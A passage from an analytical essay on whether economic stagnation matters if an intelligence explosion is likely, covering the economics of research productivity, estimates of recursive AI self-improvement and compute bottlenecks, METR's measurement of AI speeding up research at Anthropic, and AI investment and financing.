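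If MacAskill had accepted Lifland's odds on AI but kept his other views, his estimate of the chance of stagnation would have fallen from 35% to about 10%, and the gap between his estimate and Lifland's would have shrunk from tenfold to about threefold. Part of the remaining gap came from Lifland's belief that a stagnating country would try technologies that are now taboo, such as human cloning and genetic enhancement, in the hope of becoming a world power. He also suspected that official statistics miss much of the progress the internet has brought.

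The rest was about how long stagnation would last, and estimates of that are especially fragile. MacAskill's example is a 90% chance that it lasts a couple of centuries and a 10% chance that it lasts ten thousand years. The average is then 1,180 years, of which 1,000 come from the 10%. Lifland gave less than 2% to a stagnation that long, because a single country could end it by starting to grow again, and he doubted that every country would fail to do so for millennia. MacAskill's book had argued that a global culture hostile to technology, or a shrinking population, would make such an exception less likely. Lifland's drafts had a 25-fold difference, with a tenfold lower chance of stagnation and a 2.5-fold shorter length. He changed his mind after readers of the drafts defended some of the book's arguments.

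Lifland's 5% is also not the chance of a slump, because he treats stagnation and transformative AI as alternatives. A century with fifty years of slow growth and transformative AI in 2080 would count only as a century with transformative AI. Someone could therefore accept all of his numbers and still expect several decades of slow growth before transformative AI.

MacAskill thanked Lifland for the review but said he was too busy to engage with it fully. He has since moved much closer to Lifland's view on AI. "I've really changed my view on AI timelines," he told 80,000 Hours in 2025. He took seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years, and an intelligence explosion even more seriously. He said that people who reason from the details of a technology had recently made better predictions than people who assume that broad trends will continue, but noted that many expert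 forecasters still disagreed with him. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* says that a century's worth of technological progress in under ten years is likely. By the time of another 80,000 Hours interview in 2026, he was working full-time on the transition to superintelligent AI.

MacAskill's old 35% estimate for stagnation is hard to reconcile with these views. If he kept his 52% chance of stagnation without transformative AI but raised his chance of transformative AI to an illustrative 70%, his overall estimate for stagnation would fall to about 16%. In a later comment, posted as wdmacaskill, he guessed that once AI fully automates AI research, the field will make three to five years' worth of progress in one year. He gave much larger explosions a 10–20% chance. He added that how the explosion happens and who governs it matter much more than when it happens, which is also why the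 case of the weakened governments is so awkward for Alexander's argument.

Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* finds both stagnation and explosive growth plausible. It notes that the number of researchers has grown exponentially while growth per person has only held steady. This observation supports both forecasts. If growth depends so heavily on research effort, a shrinking human workforce would bring stagnation, and a rapidly growing workforce of machines might bring an explosion. The observation does not show whether machines could outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

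### From "probably" to "ignore it"

Suppose an explosion would make the slump completely irrelevant, which is the assumption most favourable to Alexander's argument. The slump would still matter in full if no explosion came. So if the chance of an explosion is p, the slump's expected importance is 1 − p times what it would be if nobody expected one. An 80% chance of an explosion leaves a fifth of that importance, and Alexander's 5–10% chance of no singularity leaves between a twentieth and a tenth.

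Even a twentieth of the harm from a worldwide slump may be a lot. Whether it justifies a particular policy depends on what the policy costs and how much good it would do without an explosion. If the chance of an explosion is 80%, that good has to be five times the cost, and if the chance is 95%, twenty times. Letting more foreign scientists work in a country's laboratories might pass either test because it costs so little.

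Paying people to have children is much harder to justify. In his conversation with Rodriguez, Wiblin roughly estimates that spending a couple of percent of national income can raise fertility by 0.2 or 0.3 children per woman. Most of the money goes to parents who would have had the children anyway. If payments raise fertility from 1.5 to 1.6, the government pays for 1.6 children to get 0.1 more, sixteen times what it would cost to pay only for the extra births. That factor is almost as large as the discount for a 95% chance of an explosion. Two policies against the same slump can easily differ in cost by more than that.

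Estimates of the stakes vary just as widely. Multiplying the chance of stagnation by its length gives about 350 expected years of stagnation on MacAskill's 2022 figures and 30 on Lifland's. MacAskill also put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI this century at 3%, while Lifland put it at 35%. Lifland's figures therefore make stagnation more than a hundred times less important, relative to AI takeover, than MacAskill's do. By comparison, moving p from 80% to 95% makes only a fourfold difference.

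The right p also depends on how soon a policy would pay off. If a reform of research funding pays off by 2034, its value should be discounted by at most half, because Alexander gives even odds of AGI by then. A child born in 2027 might start doing research in 2052, by which time Alexander's odds would leave less than a quarter of the value of raising birth rates. The true discounts would be smaller, since AGI may come years before an explosion. But quick measures against a slump would still keep more of their value than slow ones, so someone who expects AI soon has a much better reason to ignore birth rates than to ignore how well laboratories work today.

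This argument assumes that none of the slump's effects survive the explosion. If a share s of the slump's importance does survive, its expected importance is (1 − p) + ps of what it would be without an explosion, where p is the probability of an explosion. With p at 95% and s at 10%, this comes to 14.5%, almost three times the 5% that remains if nothing survives. Most of the 14.5% comes from damage that lasts through the explosion. If the explosion magnifies the damage, so that s is greater than 1, the slump's expected importance rises with the probability of an explosion.

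America's public finances are increasingly unsustainable by the usual measures. Very rapid growth from AI could change that, but Sumner warns that governments should not run their finances "on the expectation that we'll win the lottery". Lottery wins are very unlikely, however, whereas many of the AI experts he has in mind put the chance of riches close to 100%. He notes that some of the others expect human extinction, which would also make the public debt irrelevant.

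The better comparison is with someone with a four-in-five chance of a large inheritance. They can sensibly save a bit less, but they shouldn't borrow so much that they will lose their house if the money never comes. A government that expects an explosion might likewise accept somewhat more debt, but the harm from debt grows faster than the debt itself. A state that can no longer borrow in a crisis is in much worse trouble than one that pays a little more interest. Sumner's warning therefore applies most strongly to governments that would be ruined if no explosion came.

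The natural reply is that people should spend their limited time and money where they do the most good. Alexander says he isn't spending many of his "brain cycles" on the worlds without a singularity, which is reasonable for one writer choosing what to think about. Someone choosing a career who agrees with Lifland's numbers should probably work on AI. Lifland also quotes a comment by the researcher Carl Shulman that twice the chance of AGI in the next ten years justifies spending twice as much money on preparing for it.

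The same rule means spending less on the slump as an explosion becomes more likely, but still spending something. A government also has less reason than a single person to focus on one problem. It employs demographers and tax officials who would be of little use in an AI laboratory, and it has to set a research budget and an immigration policy whatever it believes about AI. Lifland gave stagnation only a 5% chance but still thought that raising fertility was probably good, though much less important than MacAskill believed.

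## Whether an intelligence explosion can happen if ideas are getting harder to find

The falling research productivity behind the slump should also slow research done by machines. If each improvement in AI takes more research than the last, the work should also get harder for AI systems that improve AI, and the explosion that was supposed to make the slump irrelevant may never happen. Anyone who predicts both a slump and an explosion seems to be applying diminishing returns to human researchers but not to AI.

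But when AI systems improve AI, they increase the capacity for research, whereas human discoveries don't create more researchers. Progress can therefore speed up even as ideas get harder to find, as long as research effort grows fast enough to more than offset the added difficulty.

### When progress speeds up

In Jones's idea production function, the growth rate of technology is α × R^λ × A^(−β), where R is research effort and A is the level of technology. Now let A stand for the efficiency of AI software, and suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. R is then proportional to A, and putting A in its place gives, with a new constant α:

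growth rate of A = α × A^(λ − β)

If λ/β is above 1, growth speeds up as the software improves. If it is below 1, growth fades. At exactly 1, the software keeps improving by the same percentage every year.

Suppose λ is 1 and β is 1/2, so the ratio is 2. Each doubling of A then takes about 71% as long as the last. If the first takes a year, the second takes eight and a half months and the third takes six. Ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, take a little over three years. In the equation, A reaches infinity soon afterwards, so in reality some limit that the equation leaves out must stop the process first.

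If β is 3/2 instead, the ratio is 2/3 and each doubling takes 41% longer than the last. The second takes seventeen months and the third takes two years. Ten doublings take about 75 years in total.

Ideas get harder to find in both examples, and a human workforce of constant size would face a slump in both:

| Length of each doubling, compared with the last | β = 1/2 | β = 3/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant human workforce | 1.41 times | 2.83 times |
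| AI researchers on a fixed number of chips | 0.71 times | 1.41 times |

A slump among human researchers can therefore occur whether or not an intelligence explosion is possible. The slump requires only that β is above zero and that the workforce no longer grows fast enough, whereas an explosion requires β to be below λ.

Cunningham and colleagues describe the same contest as two feedback loops. Better algorithms change how hard the next improvement is to find, and they also make AI more capable, which adds to the research. The combined effect, the "total elasticity", is the percentage by which the yearly gains in algorithms rise when algorithms get 1% better. In the notation above, it is 1 − β + λ. Progress accelerates when this exceeds 1, which is equivalent to λ/β exceeding 1.

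With Jones's figures for the whole economy, λ at 1 and β at 3, the ratio is only a third. If that held for AI software, each doubling would take four times as long as the last, and the objection would be right. For chips, the most famous case of ideas getting harder to find, β is only about 0.2, so the ratio is about 5. That would easily pass the test if denser chips could do the research, but they can't, and the ratio for AI software is the one that matters.

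### Estimates for AI software

The ratio λ/β can be estimated from growth rates, because it equals the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research effort when both grow steadily. If the efficiency of AI software doubled every year while research effort doubled every eighteen months, the ratio would be 1.5.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson took this approach for the research organisation Forethought in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), and argued that AI software might well pass the test. A follow-up by Davidson and Houlden, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for the ratio, with 1.2 in the middle. If equal proportional steps within that range are equally likely, the chance that the ratio exceeds 1 is about 58%.

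A ratio slightly above 1 also gives a rather gentle explosion. At 1.2, with λ at 1 and a first doubling that takes a year, ten doublings take just over six years instead of ten. Davidson and Houlden also allowed for an initial jump in speed when AI takes over the research. They put the chance that AI would make more than three years' progress in under a year at about 60%, and the chance of more than ten years' progress at about 20%.

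The estimates of the ratio have serious weaknesses. AI companies don't publish good figures on their research effort, and researchers often have to use scattered models and tests to infer how fast software improves. Results also differ between kinds of software. In *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho studied the chess program Stockfish and got a ratio of about 0.8, which would be too low for an explosion. The ratio should also drop as software approaches the best that is physically possible, so an explosion could start and then peter out.

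Computing power also grew throughout the period the estimates cover, which may have inflated them. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a new design that makes small training runs 1.1 times as efficient but very large ones four times as efficient. Someone comparing large runs would credit software with a fourfold gain, though most of it appeared only because companies had bought more chips. With a fixed number of chips, such gains would be smaller, so the true ratio would be lower than the measured one. Davidson guesses that companies measure their progress every few months, too often for growth in chips to distort the figures much. He asks them to publish the data needed to check this.

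### Scarce computing power

Better software can't produce the chips researchers need to test their ideas. If a company had a million brilliant AI researchers but no more chips than before, most of them might be waiting to run experiments. The AI researchers also run on chips, so each new one takes computing power away from experiments. Cunningham and colleagues say that computing power for training the next model could also run short, and they list data as a further bottleneck.

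How much a shortage of computing power slows research depends on how easily thinking can replace experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, enough extra thinking can make up for a fixed amount of computing power. If σ is below 1, even an infinite number of researchers could speed up the work only so much. Suppose that computing power and research labour start out equally important. Unlimited labour could then raise effective research effort sixteenfold if σ is 0.8, but only double it if σ is 0.5. If σ is zero, extra labour would add nothing.

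In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure σ with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. With their baseline model, they estimated σ at about 2.6, which would mean there is no bottleneck. In a second model, they assumed that useful experiments have to grow with the size of the best AI systems. They then estimated σ at close to zero, which would make an explosion impossible without extra chips.

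The answer depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. People who expect an explosion can argue that cleverer researchers would choose better experiments, stop hopeless ones early and learn more from each result. But if many of the best ideas work only at large scale, small experiments would miss them. Data on four companies over eleven years are not enough to settle the question.

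Scarce computing power can matter even when σ is exactly 1 and there is no ceiling. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, cites a suggestion by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that the speed of AI research is roughly proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times computing power to the power 0.45. With a fixed number of chips, doubling the number of AI researchers would then raise effective research effort by only 46%. The condition for acceleration becomes 0.55 × λ > β, so λ/β has to exceed about 1.8 instead of 1. An estimate of 1.2 for λ/β would be too low for acceleration if the "research effort" it was based on included computing power.

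In practice, the number of chips isn't fixed. Kwa says computing power is tripling every year, which on Greenblatt's figures multiplies effective research effort by about 1.6 a year, even without extra labour. So the bottleneck may prevent an explosion driven by software alone but still let AI improve very quickly.

### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad argues at length in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) against the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He thinks a claim about such fast and lasting growth needs strong evidence, and that its best-known defenders, the philosophers David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom, haven't provided it.

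One of Thorstad's main objections is diminishing returns, which he supports with the research on Moore's Law. Chalmers assumed that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Thorstad sees no good reason to expect this to hold generation after generation. Suppose a machine that is 10% more intelligent is also 10% better at designing machines. If the next 10% gain requires designers who are 20% better, the process slows down.

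The defenders' best answer is the condition on λ/β, under which diminishing returns slow the loop but stop it only if they are strong enough. Chips show that these diminishing returns can be quite mild even where research effort has had to grow eighteenfold, so falling research productivity doesn't by itself rule out an explosion. But Thorstad's complaint about evidence remains, because the defenders still have to show that the ratio for AI is above 1 and will stay there for many doublings.

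Thorstad also objects that progress usually depends on several things at once, and the one that improves most slowly limits the overall pace. If AI writes code a thousand times faster but people need a week to decide what to build, the project still takes more than a week.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a formula for the most that AI can add while people still have to do some research tasks. If AI can do a share a of the tasks and has unlimited computing power, research capacity can be at most

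1 / (1 − a)^(1/(1 − σ))

times what the people could achieve alone, where σ now measures how well one task can substitute for another. With σ at 0.5, the limit is fourfold when AI can do half the tasks, a hundredfold when it can do 90% and ten-thousandfold when it can do 99%.

Thorstad's bottleneck is therefore severe when AI does half the work and much milder when AI does nearly all of it. It disappears once AI does everything, though a shortage of chips may still limit progress. Someone who defends the intelligence explosion has to believe that AI will master the last few tasks fairly soon. If those tasks include choosing which research questions are worth asking, and AI stays bad at that, the bottleneck could last a long time.

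### How much AI is speeding up AI research

Until 2026, both sides had to rely on indirect evidence from chips, chess programs and the wider economy. Between August and October of that year, METR gathered some direct evidence by investigating how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It used internal data on models, chips and staff, and interviewed about fifteen employees. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its previous pace and that faster growth in training chips didn't explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the change to AI assistance.

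The uncertainty is large. The speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the tests, and including other companies' models lowered it to 1.4 times. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check it, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

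If the estimate is right, AI must be making researchers far more than twice as productive. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from the doubling. Models improve through better algorithms and more computing power for training. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If these are equally important and the pace of experiments doesn't increase, labour has to be multiplied by the square of the speedup in algorithms, or four to nine.

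Cotra then allows for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more help from AI. She guesses that after several months, this help would have to be worth about ten times the human labour, as if every researcher at Anthropic had ten days for each calendar day.

Both sides can find support in these figures. A tenfold increase in effective labour within a few years is more than any company could achieve by hiring, but Cotra estimates that it has only doubled the pace of progress. Diminishing returns and scarce computing power are slowing the loop a great deal, though so far they haven't stopped it from speeding up.

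Anthropic's staff informally reported a twelvefold boost, close to Cotra's figure, but such reports can be badly wrong. Kwa recalls an earlier METR experiment in which software developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Unlike Anthropic's staff, those developers had little experience with AI.

Kwa's own estimate, from July, started with the code written by Anthropic's contributors, who were producing eight times as much a day as in 2021–24. If coding had taken half of their time, and AI helped with nothing else, this would make each researcher about 2.8 times as productive (the square root of eight). Kwa lowered this to around 2.5, partly because AI may write longer code for the same job and because people now produce code they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand. Others at METR disagreed with his conclusion. With Greenblatt's exponents,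 a factor of 2.5 would make research as a whole about 1.7 times as fast.

These figures took many specialists by surprise. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times during the year, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports. (RSI is recursive self-improvement.)

At least part of the speed-up may be a one-time gain from training models to reason at length before answering. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), an ongoing discussion thread, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it began training models this way. Nobody attributed that to AIs doing the research. Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed a year or so later, perhaps because of the same one-time gain, since neither company has doubled its pace twice. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities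 accelerated?* also found that the earlier acceleration coincided with the arrival of reasoning models on three of its four measures.

The fall to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included fits this explanation fairly well. METR thinks that causes other than AI probably contributed in late 2025, but that AI is now the main cause. Its reasons for thinking so are redacted, so which explanation outsiders choose depends heavily on how much they trust METR's judgment.

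In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) now thinks that better AI adds much more research labour than he had expected, but he has only slightly changed his view of how much that labour can achieve with limited computing power. The doubling counts against the extreme view that extra labour is almost useless, and so against a σ near zero, but it doesn't rule out a ceiling at several times today's pace. Davidson considers an explosion more likely than before but "far from inevitable".

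### OpenAI's prediction scores

A second set of data appeared in November, when Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's record of its models' pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. This loss measures how badly a language model predicts text, which it is trained to do before it learns to hold a conversation. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the loss of thirteen models on a sample of OpenAI's code that had been kept out of their training. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast.

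The timing of OpenAI's own successes and failures might explain this bend, which looks like the one an explosion would produce. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI failed for two years to make this stage of training work at larger scale, and that when it succeeded, the gains from two years of ordinary human research and a stock of unused computing power arrived together. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but thinks it should be the default explanation. It fits an observation by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, which was almost three years older. Mowshowitz also notes that Ord suspects the bend may be an artefact of how OpenAI measured the loss, but Mowshowitz doubts this.

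Loss is also an incomplete measure of what AI can do. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own curve in reply and noted that loss doesn't capture the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write software. METR researchers have since tried to explain why broader indexes of AI ability show no matching bend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). A sevenfold acceleration in one score is therefore weaker evidence for the loop than a doubling in Anthropic's overall progress.

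### Forecasts at the end of 2026

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group best known for its scenario *AI 2027*, changed its forecasts sharply after METR's report on Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect AI that could replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow AI progress a lot. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually everything before 2028. Less than three months earlier, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who had the earliest forecast for AI that could replace those researchers, gave only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029.

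They estimate that AI had sped up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7, and used several methods to work out what this implies. Extending the recent rise in AI's research ability in a straight line points to the second half of 2027, and extending staff reports of their own productivity points to mid-2028. Neither method assumes that automation will speed up progress any further. They also ran their existing model and kept only the simulated futures that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up, which gave a median date of February 2027.

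The last result deserves the least weight. Even in the most aggressive version of the model, the chance of so large a speed-up by November had been less than 4%, so the date comes from the model's most unusual simulations. When something happens that a model rated so unlikely, part of the model may be wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for a flaw but reached no firm conclusion.

Their forecasts and Cotra's warnings also start from the same METR estimate, so they aren't two independent reasons to expect an explosion. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. If most of Anthropic's speed-up was a one-time gain from reasoning models, both forecasts are too early.

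However, sceptics have a poor recent record. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared eighteen months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting world events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, and only the heads of AI companies tended to be too optimistic, though not by much. This is a good reason not to dismiss a forecast just because it sounds extreme. But Todd scored forecasts of steady progress over a year or two, and an explosion would need progress to keep accelerating.

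The writer Ramez Naam thinks the forecasters are looking at the wrong tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of task AI can do, as estimated from benchmark scores, with the length it completes in actual work at OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. He says the gap has been growing.

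AI can speed up research a great deal without handling long projects alone, because people can break the projects into short tasks and check the results. But the research then still depends on people. If Naam is right, the last few tasks in the formula above may take much longer to automate than the AI Futures Project expects.

### AI ability and economic output

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI is transformative and that its abilities will keep improving quickly. They take seriously the idea that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this leads to superintelligence. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose answers people can check and its performance on open-ended ones. They think that how quickly AI affects the world will depend more on how fast people and organisations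 change than on AI's abilities.

Their view is compatible with a high λ/β for AI software. An AI system could become a thousand times better at designing software while hospitals, courts and builders took decades to reorganise their work around it. AI ability would then explode without an explosion in economic output, at least for a time.

Whether output would follow depends on how much of the rest of research AI takes over. Suppose ideas across the economy get harder to find at the rate Jones uses, with β at 3 and λ at 1. If machines did all the research and their numbers grew by 30% a year, technology could grow by 10% a year, ten times as fast as in his examples. Research effort would then be growing fast enough to overcome the decline in productivity seen among human researchers.

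Now suppose AI can do only half the research tasks outside software, because people still have to run trials, obtain permission and persuade others to use the results. With σ at 0.5, even unlimited AI raises research effort only fourfold. Growth jumps from 1% to 4% a year, but research effort then stops growing while ideas keep getting harder to find, so after twenty-five years growth is back at 1% and still falling.

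The argument that an intelligence explosion would make a slump irrelevant depends on an explosion in economic output large enough to make up for the lost growth. The argument that a slump would buy time for safe AI depends only on AI becoming capable enough to be dangerous, which could happen while most of the economy was still growing at 1% a year.

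## Whether a slowdown would delay advanced AI

The two arguments conflict over whether a slump would delay advanced AI. A slump would allow more time to make AI safe only if it caused a delay, and in that case it could hardly be irrelevant.

The conflict disappears if the slump is irrelevant only to living standards. An intelligence explosion that made up decades of lost growth in a few years would leave people about as rich as they would otherwise have become, even if it came ten years late. The slump would then matter mainly because it delayed the explosion, so anyone who holds this view can't also say that people should ignore the slump. The conflict also disappears if the delay is too short to matter, but then the slump wouldn't buy useful time to make AI safe.

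### The size of the delay

Suppose that advanced AI requires a fixed amount of further inputs, counting researchers, chips and electricity together. Call this amount K, measured in years' worth of inputs at today's rate. If inputs never grew, AI would arrive in K years. If they grow at a rate g, they add up to (e^(gT) − 1)/g over T years. Setting this total equal to K gives the arrival time:

T = ln(1 + gK) / g

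With K at 50, AI arrives in about 30.5 years if inputs grow by 3% a year, and in about 40.5 years if a slump cuts their growth to 1%. With K at 3, the same slump delays AI by one month.

| K | Arrival at 3% growth | Arrival at 1% growth | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.9 years | 3.0 years | 1 month |
| 10 | 8.7 years | 9.5 years | 9 months |
| 20 | 15.7 years | 18.2 years | 2.6 years |
| 50 | 30.5 years | 40.5 years | 10 years |
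| 100 | 46.2 years | 69.3 years | 23 years |

The delay is tiny when K is small because growth has had little time to compound. Alexander gives even odds of AGI by 2034 and a 75% chance by 2045. A slump that began now would delay the first date by about eight months and the second by almost four years. The AI Futures Project expects AI that can replace the best AI researchers in 2027, and the slump would delay that by less than a week. So a slump would add a useful amount of time only if advanced AI is still decades away.

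The formula leaves out a good deal. Nobody knows K, and one good idea could halve it. AI that helps with its own development adds to the inputs as the goal gets closer, which shortens the last stretch and therefore the delay. The formula also treats inputs as interchangeable, though more researchers can't make up for a lack of electricity. And it counts past inputs forever, which is reasonable for knowledge but not for chips, which wear out.

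The most important omission is that AI's inputs don't have to grow at the same rate as the economy, and in recent years they have grown far faster.

### Taking a larger share

The big cloud companies, known as hyperscalers, pay for most of the data centres that AI needs. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) reports in *Financing the AI Buildout* that capital spending by five of them rose from about $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025, with more than $800 billion projected for 2026. At the projected 2026 rate, they would spend in about six years what would take fifty years at the 2020 rate.

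The companies did this by taking a larger share of the economy. *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast* (Slok, 2026) reports that hyperscalers' capital spending rose from 0.3% of GDP in 2019 to 1.4% in 2025, and that forecasters expect it to be about 3% of GDP a year from 2027 to 2029. Between 2019 and 2025 the share rose by 29% a year, so it hardly mattered whether the economy grew by 1% or 3% a year.

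The table below shows how this changes the ten-year delay. K is 50 throughout, and AI's inputs grow 27 percentage points faster than the economy while their share is rising.

| AI's share of the economy | Arrival without a slump | Arrival with a slump | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 30.5 years | 40.5 years | 10 years |
| Rises for five years, then levels off | 12.6 years | 14.2 years | 19 months |
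| Keeps rising | 9.2 years | 9.7 years | 5 months |

The share of GDP spent on AI can't keep rising for long. Starting from 3%, three doublings would take it to 24%, which is more than all private investment in America today. After that, spending on AI could grow only as fast as the economy, and a slump would have its full effect. A rising share therefore protects AI from a slump for perhaps a decade. If advanced AI is close, it would arrive before then.

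The record since the 2000s also suggests that AI can advance in a slow economy. Productivity in rich countries has grown slowly since about 2005, but in that time AI went from recognising pictures badly to writing most of the code at leading laboratories. For most of that period, it didn't need a larger share of national spending on equipment. American investment in computers, telecoms equipment and data centre buildings was stable from 2009 to 2024, averaging 1.3% of GDP (Klein 2026, *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom*). It then roughly doubled, to 2.5% by the third quarter of 2026.

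AI could grow this way because it was small. Its developers could use a thousand times as much computing power by buying better chips and taking a larger share of existing computing budgets. That is much harder now that AI projects are among the largest investments in the country, so the record is only a rough guide to the next twenty years.

Investors have recently moved into AI while much other investment has shrunk. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, found that American private investment outside computing, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. Over the past year, spending on new factories fell by 22%, and spending on new offices and warehouses fell by 13% each. AI isn't necessarily the cause, though the boom has helped push up interest rates, which hurts builders. We would probably see a similar pattern if AI escaped a general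 slump.

### How a slump could reach AI

*Is There a Valley of Bad Civilizational Adequacy?*, a forum essay about the side effects of growth, lists several ways faster growth could bring AI sooner: high-skill immigration and cheap housing would bring more clever people together in technology hubs, cheap energy would lower the cost of experiments, and a growing economy would attract more money for research. By the same reasoning, a slump would delay AI. The essay also allows that these effects could be negligible, for instance because AI arrives before they have built up.

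The essay probably overstates the importance of electricity prices. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a 200-megawatt AI campus costs about $8.2 billion, of which $5.6 billion is for computing equipment. At $80 per megawatt-hour, the campus would use about $140 million of electricity a year. If the equipment lasts five years, it costs about eight times as much per year as the electricity. Getting connected to the grid is a much bigger problem, and Van Nieuwerburgh considers access to reliable power, transmission lines and suitable sites as important to AI's expansion as advances in models and chips. A country that had become bad at building power lines would slow AI's progress even if its GDP were growing well.

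An innovation slump would affect chips more directly than any other input to AI. AI companies get more computing power each year partly by spending more and partly because chips improve. If a slump cut the yearly improvement in computing power per dollar from, say, 35% to 20%, it would slow AI far more than a fall in economic growth from 3% to 1%. Bloom and colleagues showed that chip research needs ever more people, but chipmakers with eager customers can keep hiring when other industries can't. A slump confined to America would do less harm if, as Furman assumes, about three-quarters of the extra spending on data centres goes on imports.

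A shortage of researchers would take a long time to affect AI. OpenAI's staff has grown about 1.6-fold a year, faster than any national workforce could grow, so AI companies must be drawing people from elsewhere. They can keep doing so while the total number of researchers falls, which would make the slump worse in other fields without slowing AI much.

A slowdown could raise or lower demand for AI. Customers in a slow economy have less to spend, but employers who can't find workers have a good reason to pay for AI that can do the work.

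### Borrowed money

AI companies now need outside funding to take a larger share. In 2026 the five hyperscalers' capital spending was set to exceed their combined operating cash flow for the first time, so they have to borrow or find partners. Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) anticipated this in January in *Financing the AI boom*. They judged the risks to the economy moderate, but thought the boom could last only if AI companies met high expectations for their earnings.

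By November the European Central Bank had counted more than $4 trillion of off-balance-sheet commitments at eight AI and technology companies, according to *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Many of these are promises to rent data centres and chips that someone else owns and has borrowed against. Chipmakers also finance some of their own customers, which makes real demand hard to gauge.

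Investors were already nervous. On 5 November the Nasdaq 100 was heading for a loss of more than $2 trillion amid fears that the Democrats' midterm victory would slow the building of data centres (Reuters, *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day*, 2026). Later that month the Nasdaq fell 10% in its worst week since 2020 (Croucher, *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*, 2026).

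None of this came from a slowdown in innovation. Voters disliked data centres, and central banks were raising interest rates because of inflation, which the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) traces partly to rising energy prices. A long slump might even make AI easier to finance, because slow growth usually lowers interest rates, and savers with few other promising investments might lend to AI companies cheaply. But if lenders doubted that customers in a stagnant economy could ever pay enough for AI, they would stop lending, and AI's share could fall quickly.

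The delay from such a reversal might still be fairly short. Reuters reported that analysts at the bank UBS estimated that pauses in construction could put at risk about 30% of the data centre capacity America expects to add in 2028. If capacity would otherwise grow by half that year, losing 30% of the additions would leave it about three months behind, so it would take several such years to delay AI by a year.

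Croucher argues that bad news for AI's investors needn't hold back AI, and compares the boom with the telecoms boom of the late 1990s. Many of the companies that laid the cables went bankrupt, but demand eventually caught up and the networks were used. The comparison is a little too optimistic, because cables last for decades, whereas about two-thirds of the cost of an AI campus is equipment that ages within a few years. Chips that sat idle for five years after a crash would be worth little when demand returned.

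An AI crash wouldn't amount to a slump either. Using the Federal Reserve's economic model, Furman estimated that if the data centre boom ended and the gains in AI shares vanished, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second. So AI and the rest of the economy could each slow without much affecting the other.

### Slower growth in computing power

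*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how slower growth in computing power would affect AI progress. It measures AI's ability by its time horizon, which is the length of software task, in human working time, that AI can complete with a 50% success rate. From 2019 to 2025 this doubled about every seven months, while OpenAI's computing power for research and training grew at a steady rate.

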